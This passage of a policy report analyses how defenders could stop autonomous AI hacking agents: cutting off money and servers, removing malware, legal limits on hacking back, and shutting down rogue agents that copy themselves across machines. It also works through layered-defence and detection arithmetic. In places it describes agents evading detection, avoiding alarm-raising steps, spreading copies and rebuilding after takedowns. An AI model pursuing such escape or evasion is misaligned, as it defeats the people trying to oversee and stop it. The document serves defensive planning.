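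Freezing an agent's money seldom stops an intrusion that is already under way. An agent that rents 100 processors at $3 an hour each needs $7,200 a day, but if it has paid for the month in advance, it can keep running until the month ends. Freezing money works better against long campaigns, and best against an agent that has to earn its own money, which in this example means about $216,000 every 30 days. An agent that hijacks other people's computers can avoid much of this cost.

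Some payment rules are getting stricter. A US law enacted in July 2025 requires issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money) to be able to freeze them when lawfully ordered to. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. From July 2027, the European Union will ban cryptocurrency exchanges from offering anonymous accounts. Neither rule is specifically about AI agents. Payment companies could go further and let only registered agents open accounts or make large payments, though an attacker could get around this by paying a person to open the account.

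### Domains, servers and traffic

Malicious software often finds its controller through a domain name, the readable form of an internet address. A court can order the company that manages the name to redirect it, so that infected machines contact the police instead. Network operators can also discard traffic to an address, which is called blackholing. Both methods work well at first, but attackers have often recovered.

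In November 2008 two network operators disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company that housed the control servers of several spam botnets. Worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds almost immediately, but by Google's count it was back to its old level in about four months. A few days after the disconnection, McColo briefly got back online through another operator. The people behind one botnet used those hours to direct their infected machines to new servers in Russia.

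Microsoft measured the attackers' recovery more closely in October 2020, when a US court let it act against TrickBot, a botnet that ransomware gangs used to get into networks. Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers they had identified, then 58 of the 59 that the operators tried to add. Continuing after the first strike brought the total to 120 of 128 servers, or 94%, by 18 October. TrickBot was active again within months.

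Seizing a shared domain can cut off many innocent users. In June 2014 Microsoft took control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a service that gives home and business computers a fixed name. Criminals were using some of the names. Microsoft meant to block only the harmful traffic, but its systems couldn't handle the volume, and No-IP said millions of legitimate addresses stopped working. Microsoft later returned the domains.

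Police have since learned to go after servers, domains, money and people together. In the first round of Operation Endgame, in May 2024, police forces from several countries took down more than 100 servers, took control of over 2,000 domains and arrested four people. In a second round a year later, they took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and seized €3.5 million in cryptocurrency. In a third, in November 2025, they took down more than 1,000 servers. The second round again targeted TrickBot and Bumblebee, two of the six malware families targeted in the first, so arrests and seizures had not permanently stopped them. But the operators had to rebuild each time, and naming suspects makes it riskier for others to work with those suspects.

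Cooperation between countries is often the slowest part of cutting off an agent's resources. In 2013 a White House review panel found that foreign requests for electronic records held in the United States took about ten months on average. Police forces that already work together can be much quicker, but an agent can move to a server in another country within minutes.

Blocking is harder still if the attacker hides behind Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. An internet provider can see that a machine is using Tor, but not which hidden server it is contacting. By one estimate, running enough Tor relays to have a 90% chance of finding a particular hidden server within a month would cost a defender about $80,000 a month. A police force could afford that for a major case, but it would be too slow for Northgate. Watching the relays would also raise privacy concerns for Tor's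 legitimate users.

### Removing software from victims' machines

Taking down a control server leaves the malicious software on victims' machines, where a new server may be able to control it. Police can sometimes remove the software remotely, but in the United States they need a warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Since 2016, one judge has been able to approve searches of hacked computers spread over five or more court districts, which saves investigators from applying in each.

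In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete web shells, small programs that let an intruder return, from hundreds of American email servers. The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the intruders in, so a server could have been hacked again the same day if its owner took no further action. It also did not look for anything else the intruders had left behind.

A later operation targeted PlugX, malware that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used to control Windows computers. French police and the security firm Sekoia had gained control of a server that the infected machines contacted, and found that PlugX had a built-in self-delete command. The FBI tested the command and sent it to about 4,258 American computers under nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. The removal took more than four months because each warrant had a time limit and infected machines were not always online.

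A botnet can return even after police remove its software from infected computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, which had infected more than 1.6 million computers. In April, they used those servers to uninstall the malware. Emotet returned ten months after the takeover because its operators used TrickBot to install it on machines that TrickBot already controlled.

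A kill switch, a condition that makes malicious software stop, can be much faster. The WannaCry worm checked whether a particular domain existed and stopped if it did. On 12 May 2017 a British researcher registered the domain for about $10 to study the worm, and unknowingly halted most of its spread within hours. Versions with a different domain, or without the check, appeared within days. In 2023 somebody shut down most of Mozi, a botnet of home routers and other devices, by sending a stop command signed with its creators' secret key. The security firm ESET suspected the creators or the Chinese authorities.

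These methods relied on every copy of the software behaving the same way. If an agent varies the programs it leaves behind, a warrant that describes one may not cover the next, and a single uninstall command won't remove them all. A government could build a signed stop command into its own agents, but Just Security warns that agents designed to defeat defences would be the most able to resist being switched off.

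### Private companies acting in other people's systems

A security firm may find an attacker's server long before the police have a warrant, but the law in most countries forbids it to break in. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both make unauthorised access a crime, and neither has a general exception for self-defence. The American information-sharing law of 2015 protects defensive measures on a company's own systems, but not measures that damage other people's systems. A bill to let victims enter an attacker's computer under certain conditions was introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 but failed both times.

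Companies can lawfully close accounts, block traffic on their own networks, give evidence to the police and, as Microsoft has done, ask a court for control of servers or domains.

The White House wants companies to do more, and its March 2026 strategy promises them incentives "to identify and disrupt adversary networks". The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) compares this to the long-running debate about hacking back. The previous administration wanted companies to work with it against attackers, whereas the new strategy suggests that they would confront attackers directly and independently. It leaves open who would vet the companies and approve their targets, which tools they could use, and whether they would be protected from lawsuits. The strategy also can't change criminal law by itself. According to Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases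 Cyber Strategy* (2026), private disruption will probably need legal and regulatory changes.

The main arguments for letting companies act are their speed and knowledge. They run most of the networks and cloud services that agents use, employ many of the specialists, and often see an attack first. Police can't take on every case, and getting a warrant can take weeks, which is too slow when an intruder can finish within hours.

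The first argument against companies counterattacking is that they may misidentify the attacker, as even Hugging Face did. If an attacker is working through a clinic's computers, a counterattack could shut the clinic down. It could also destroy evidence or ruin a police operation. If the targeted server is in China or Russia, the government there may assume that Washington ordered the counterattack, and the company's staff could face arrest when they travel.

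Agents strengthen the argument for speed, but they also increase the damage a wrong guess could do. In the same strategy, the White House promises to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption". A company that let an agent choose and attack targets by itself could make hundreds of mistakes before anyone noticed. Faster warrants would be a better answer. Judges could be on call at night, and companies could prepare the evidence and technical work in advance. A public official would remain responsible for deciding whose computer to enter.

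### Agents that can carry on without a provider

The effect of these measures depends largely on where the model runs. An agent that uses a closed model through its developer's service stops working when the developer closes the account, unless it has another to switch to. If the attacker uses the closed model only for the hardest steps, closing the account makes the agent less capable but doesn't stop it.

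An agent on the attacker's own computers has no such account to lose. If copies run in several places, losing one server may not matter much either. A conventional botnet stops operating when its control servers disappear, until somebody sets up new ones, but a copy of an agent with its own model could decide for itself where to go next. Programs the agent has left inside victims' networks might also make simple decisions without contacting anyone. TrickBot's operators needed days to add 59 servers, but an agent might take minutes if it already had the accounts to rent them.

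Large models are harder to hide than botnets, which gives defenders an advantage against agents. A botnet can run on cheap home routers, but a large model needs expensive hardware, which is found in far fewer places. The owners of such hardware also tend to notice when somebody else is using it.

An agent that spreads is much easier to eliminate early. Suppose the authorities have a 95% chance of finding and shutting down each machine that runs a full copy, independently of the others. Their chance of getting every machine is 86% if there are three, 60% if there are ten and 0.6% if there are 100. On average, five of the 100 would survive. If the agent could double its number of machines every week, it would be back to 100 in a little over four weeks.

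Those figures assume that a surviving copy has the money and skill to rebuild. No publicly known agent has yet had to support itself financially. An attacker's agent would usually have help from a person, who could restart the operation but could also be arrested. If nobody controls the agent, there is nobody to arrest or negotiate with, and police would have to find every working copy or leave the survivors too few resources to continue.

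The best time to stop such an agent is therefore while it still runs on machines that one organisation controls. OpenAI could end the tests behind the Hugging Face attack with a single decision because the agents had not copied themselves elsewhere. A developer should decide in advance who can make that decision at night, and let them act on weaker evidence than a court would require. Stopping a harmless test wastes some computing time, whereas an escaped agent could require police action in dozens of countries.

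### Data centres, countries and the whole internet

If an agent has taken over the software that manages a data centre, digital shutdown commands may no longer work, and someone may have to disconnect the power or network cables by hand. The operator can do this in its own building. A government needs legal powers to force the operator to do so, and these vary by country. The shutdown also cuts off every other customer there, possibly including hospitals, so whoever orders it needs good evidence that the agent is in that building and that closing its accounts won't be enough.

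A government can also disconnect much of a country. In January 2011 Egypt's government tried to suppress protests by making internet providers withdraw the routes that other networks used to reach them. Most of the country was offline within about an hour. The shutdown lasted five days, and the OECD estimated its direct cost at no less than $90 million. A similar shutdown would presumably cost far more today in a country whose payments and hospitals depend on the internet.

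In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do at short notice against an agent that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. He looks at shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons in space, and releasing other AI systems to hunt the agent. He doesn't expect any of these to work reliably.

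One way to shut down the internet is to apply Egypt's method globally, which would require all the largest network operators to withdraw their routes at about the same time. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States. Another way is to switch off the 13 root servers of the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. This would be easier to arrange because twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. But an agent could use numerical addresses directly much more easily than people could.

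Cutting physical connections would take longer. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 submarine cables are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private lines and satellites would still work. At best, a shutdown would contain the agent. People would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet to coordinate.

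The nuclear option would use the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, which can damage electronics below. The strongest effect covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably, and data centres may be among the better protected. The pulse might well do more damage to power grids, which people also depend on. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. If the authorities know which data centres an agent is using, Vermeer would rather cut their power.

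Hunting the agent with another AI is more targeted, but the technology is speculative and people could lose control of the hunter too.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which players advised an American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was behind the attack was important for shaping the international response. A government that isn't sure whether it faces a rogue agent or a hostile state would find it hard to ask its rivals to switch off their networks.

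Vermeer concludes that preventing such a situation matters most, and that countries should plan together before a crisis. Some of that planning would be useful even if no agent spreads around the world. Cloud companies and governments could agree now on who can order a data centre to disconnect a customer at night, and test whether the person on duty answers the phone.

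## Dividing effort between the layers

Northgate's IT manager may have ten hours a month for security. Cloud companies and governments have far more, but they also have to choose between another barrier, better detection and a faster response. Simple arithmetic helps with that choice.

### What another barrier or alarm is worth

Suppose an intruder has to get past four barriers: a patched server, multi-factor authentication, an internal firewall and restricted permissions. Each stops 70% of the attempts that reach it, independently of the others. An attempt then has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.81%, chance of getting past all four. An agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts would still succeed about eight times on average, and has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once.

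Six more barriers of the same quality would cut that 99.97% to 0.6%, but only if all ten failed independently, and they seldom do. A stolen administrator password might defeat them all. If 2% of attempts exploit such a shared weakness and the rest face the four barriers as before, each attempt's chance of success is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0081, or about 2.8%. A fifth barrier would lower it to 2.2%, while halving the share of attempts that exploit the weakness would lower it to 1.8%. The IT manager might therefore do better to remove an unnecessary administrator account than to buy another security product.

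An intruder also has to avoid notice. Take an intrusion of 32 steps, as on AISI's small test network, that ends as soon as defenders notice it. If they have a 5% chance of noticing each step, the intruder finishes 19% of the time (0.95 to the power of 32). If they have a 10% chance, it finishes 3.4% of the time. Two changes make the results worse for the defenders:

| Situation | Intruder finishes, 5% detection per step | Intruder finishes, 10% detection per step |
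|---|---|---|
| 32 steps, and the first alarm ends the intrusion | 19% | 3.4% |
| 32 steps, but the response takes as long as ten steps | 32% | 10% |
| Only 16 steps, and the first alarm ends the intrusion | 44% | 19% |

An intruder that needs half as many steps cancels out a doubling of the detection rate.

Real agents break these assumptions in ways that can help either the defender or the attacker. A thousand copies of one model may all fail at the same barrier, so they can amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent attempts. But copies that share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did on their message boards, improve with each failure. An agent can also avoid the steps most likely to raise an alarm. Detection at one step is also seldom independent of detection at the next. If a company's monitoring catches every step of one intrusion in twenty and misses every step of the others, the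 average detection rate is still 5% per step, but the intruder finishes 95% of the time.

The range tests can't provide better figures. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, but the AI Security Institute cautions that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts.

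### Lohn's model of attackers that learn

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies what happens to layered defence when attackers are both numerous and inventive. Lohn starts with a general form of the calculation above. If *n* barriers each fail with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)*ᴺ*.

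In one of his examples, ten barriers that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attempts at about one in a thousand. By the same formula, adding 17 barriers would keep the risk at about that level even if the number of attempts grew a millionfold, to five million.

Lohn gives every barrier the same strength, which lets the most attempts through for a given average failure rate. Four barriers that each fail 30% of the time let through 0.81% of attempts. If two fail 10% of the time and two fail 50%, the average is still 30%, but only 0.25% of attempts get through. A defender can gain more by making a couple of barriers very strong than by improving all of them a little, if the cost is similar.

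In his second model, a barrier only has to delay the intruder until somebody notices. The chance of passing *n* barriers unnoticed is e^(−*λτn*), where *λ* is the rate at which defenders detect intruders and *τ* is the time each barrier takes to overcome. If both sides become twice as fast, this chance stays the same, although the attacker can fit in more attempts. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, with ten barriers and *λτ* initially equal to 1, the chance rises from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 148.

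Lohn points out that defenders can deliberately slow some actions, for example by requiring a person to approve risky ones or by limiting file transfers. Agents also can't speed up everything, since stolen files can't be transferred faster than the network allows.

The third model comes closest to how an agent behaves. An attacker keeps trying each barrier until it gets through, and never has to break that barrier again. Every barrier eventually fails, so only detection can stop the attacker. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 barriers, each of which takes 20 attempts on average to break. If defenders detect 5% of attempts, the risk of at least one breach is just under 5% by his formula. If they detect 10%, it falls to about one in 100 million.

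Mittelsteadt and colleagues use this study to argue that detection should be a strategic priority because modest improvements sharply cut attackers' success. But the study does not measure real intrusions, and the improvement in the example is a doubling, which is not modest.

Lohn's formula also assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts, which matters a great deal here because some of the 100,000 attackers will be lucky. At each barrier, an attempt has a 5% chance of getting through and almost the same chance of failing and giving the attacker away. An attacker is therefore about as likely to pass a barrier as to be detected there. About one in 22,000 passes all 15 barriers, so four or five of the 100,000 would get in. The table compares the risk of at least one breach under Lohn's formula and under this calculation.

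| Case | Lohn's formula | If the number of attempts varies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Just under 5% | 99% |
| Detection doubled to 10% | 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |
| Attempts needed per barrier doubled to 40 | 1 in 100 million | 0.9% |
| Barriers doubled to 30 | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |

The claim about detection still holds after the correction, since doubling the detection rate still turns a near-certain breach into an unlikely one. But making each barrier twice as hard to break reduces the chance of a breach slightly more, and doubling the number of barriers reduces it further still. The model is therefore no reason to prefer detection to hardening, and the choice depends on which improvement is cheaper. Thirty barriers that fail independently are probably more than any small organisation could build.

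Two of Lohn's other assumptions favour the defender. The first is that defenders who catch an attacker can tell from their logs which barriers it broke, and repair all of them. The second is that attackers don't share what they have learned, although people who use the same framework or forum easily could. A third assumption favours the attacker, because the model leaves out the fact that a repair made after one attack also stops other attackers.

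CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an article in which Lohn sounded less hopeful, warning that defence in depth could break down against adaptive, large-scale attackers. This warning is compatible with his model, because layers fail if an agent can work through them one at a time unobserved, but can hold if somebody notices the breaches and repairs them.

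### How the layers depend on one another

Delaying the spread of a capability helps only if defenders use the time. Suppose controls keep a new hacking ability away from most attackers for six months, which is roughly how far open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones. If a patch is ready on the first day and half the unpatched systems install it every 55 days, about 10% are still vulnerable when the six months end. If the patch takes five months to write, about 69% are still vulnerable.

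A British government pilot found the same bottleneck. Its staff used leading models to look for flaws in departments' public code, and filtered out doubtful findings so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that every finding still had to go through the ordinary patching process. The next phase will cover more departments and private code, so that process will have more to handle.

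Disruption depends on detection even more directly, because defenders can't suspend a rented machine or block a control channel until they know which one the attacker is using. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that governments need detection to judge how serious the threat is and where to spend money. Some hardening, such as writing safer code, doesn't depend on detection, which is a good reason to start there.

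The other layers also support detection. Hardening causes an agent to make more failed attempts, and each one gives defenders a chance to notice the agent. Controls on model weights keep some attackers on a developer's own service, where the developer can watch them and close their accounts.

### Restricting models or equipping defenders

A restriction that keeps a strong model from attackers also keeps it from most defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need offensive agents to predict what attackers will do. Attackers with open-weight models can target the many niche and custom systems that used to be too much work.

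Restrictions on model access can also divide countries into those that have the best models and those that don't. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares a country without them to a poorly funded organisation running old systems. Its enemies may attack with these models while its own defenders can't get them because of price, lack of infrastructure or another state's export decision. A country with access can lose it if the exporting state reverses its decision.

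Access to each capability should depend on whether attackers can already get it elsewhere and how many people a defender's repairs would protect. As IAPS suggests, restricting a capability makes little sense once an open-weight model offers it. Until then, the makers of widely used software should get access first, with a set date for widening it to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious and treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question.

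### Watching an intruder or removing it

A security team that watches an intruder for a while before removing it may discover its other ways in, its other victims and its goal. If the team removes the intruder at once, it may miss a second foothold and let the attacker return. But the intruder can do damage while the team watches.

Whether a team keeps watching an intruder or removes it should usually depend on the intruder's speed. Suppose another hour of watching would cut the chance that the intruder returns after removal from 40% to 20%, and a second break-in would do as much harm as letting this one finish. The extra hour is then worthwhile only if the intruder has less than a 25% chance of finishing in that time. A person working slowly over three weeks almost certainly won't finish in that hour. An agent that needs three hours in total has roughly a one in three chance, so the team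 should remove it.

The team can learn more without taking that risk by copying the machine's memory and disk before disconnecting it, or by moving the intruder into an isolated decoy, which worked well in tests on web applications. A cloud provider that sees one of its machines attacking other people has less excuse to watch, because those people bear the losses. It should at least warn them before deciding to wait.

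### Acting fast or keeping services running

Automatic responses can match an agent's speed, but a mistaken one can disrupt the systems it is meant to protect. According to Martin, the NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks some directors may hardly care whether an intruder or a bungled defence brought down their systems.

Let *C* be the cost of a mistaken disconnection and *B* the damage prevented by disconnecting a machine immediately instead of waiting for a person to decide. Automatic disconnection is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). For an office laptop, *C* might be $100 and *B* $9,900, so the chance only has to be above 1%. For a hospital's patient records system, *C* might be $300,000 and *B* $100,000, so it would have to be above 75%.

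*B* also depends on how soon a person can respond. Automation saves a great deal if nobody will see the alert until Monday, but if someone on duty can look at it within five minutes, automation saves little and the threshold rises. Where a wrong disconnection could injure a patient, a dollar figure isn't an adequate guide, and a person should make the decision.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

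People who argue about the "offence-defence balance" often mean different things by it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings, including how much damage attacks do, how stable relations between states are and how difficult each side's work is. Most of the current dispute is about the last of these.

Chismon thinks attackers have the advantage for now, partly because their agents get clearer feedback. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. A firewall rule, for instance, can block customers as well as attackers. Chismon therefore expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence catches up, and tells organisations not to wait for it.

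Some evidence supports this. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security*, most security agents do work that gives immediate, checkable feedback. Attacks can also be very cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run on AISI's hardest network took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in patches submitted to maintainers. These attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and automated defences caught around 62% of them. The cost ratio applies only to this kind of attack and, according to the paper, defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run.

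The best evidence on the other side is a study by the economist Mosk of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. Mosk compared 13 large American organisations in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%.

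That last figure measures the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited. The number they exploited didn't change compared with large non-Chinese firms. If a maker goes from disclosing 1,000 flaws to 2,500 and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share falls by 60% even though no attacks were prevented. The result is good evidence that publishing many more flaws didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that it hurt them. Some of the benefit may take years to appear, as attackers look for flaws that no longer exist.

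Mosk notes other limits to the study. Anthropic chose the participants, the Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and the data can't show whether customers installed the patches. Mosk also found an indirect benefit for companies left out. Independent researchers who had worked only on the participants' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

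Better tools for finding flaws can help attackers at first and the software's maker later, because the number of flaws is limited. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites Garfinkel and Dafoe, who asked in 2019 what happens when both sides invest more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the maker and the attackers each find some at random. If each finds 10, attackers have about nine that the maker missed. That number rises to about 25 if each finds 50, then falls to about nine if each finds 90 and about one if each finds 99.

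That works only if customers install the patches. A customer who installs 70% of them leaves attackers about 33 usable flaws when each side finds 90, and still 30 when each finds 99. New code adds flaws too, so the maker has to keep searching.

Chismon and Mosk mostly describe different defenders. A software maker can test a repair before releasing it, and already seems to benefit from AI about as much as attackers do. An organisation that has to protect live systems with few staff is worse off than a year ago, and will probably stay that way until patches install automatically and automated responses become safer.

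### Priorities for a hospital, a cloud provider and a government

| Defender | Do first | Do next | Leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hospital | Reduce internet exposure, turn on automatic updates, test backups | Pay for shared monitoring day and night | Studying agents, controlling models |
| Cloud provider | Protect the software that manages customers' machines | Detect and suspend machines that attack others | Deciding which countries may use a model |
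| Government | Pay for repairs in essential services | Speed up warrants and the sharing of warnings | Running every organisation's defences |

A small hospital should spend most of its effort on hardening, because that keeps working when nobody is there. Detection works only if someone can respond. Suppose the hospital could catch 10% of an agent's steps, but only during a 40-hour working week. An agent that started at a random time and finished within hours would complete its 32 steps about 77% of the time. A shared service that ran around the clock would cut that to 19%, even if it caught only 5% of steps. The hospital can let software disconnect office computers, but a person should decide whether to disconnect clinical equipment, and staff need to have practised working on paper.

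A cloud provider can connect attacks from its customers' machines that look unrelated to the victims, and it can stop a machine within minutes, so it should spend far more than a hospital on detection and disruption. Its worst risk is a shared weakness, such as a flaw in its management software that could expose every customer at once. It can also harden thousands of small organisations by making a second login step and protected backups the default, so most hospitals would benefit without having to read any guidance.

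Governments should fund what the market doesn't. The NCSC warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Hospitals and water companies can't replace their old systems in that time without help. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC also says attackers can already cut reconnaissance and vulnerability discovery from weeks to minutes.

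Repairs should come before an autonomous defence such as Cyber Shield, because technicians can start on them now. A government should also press developers to protect model weights, because only it can contribute secret intelligence about foreign spies. It should also pay for range tests with a human security team on duty. These tests would replace the assumed 5% and 10% detection rates with measured ones, and would cost far less than a national defence system.
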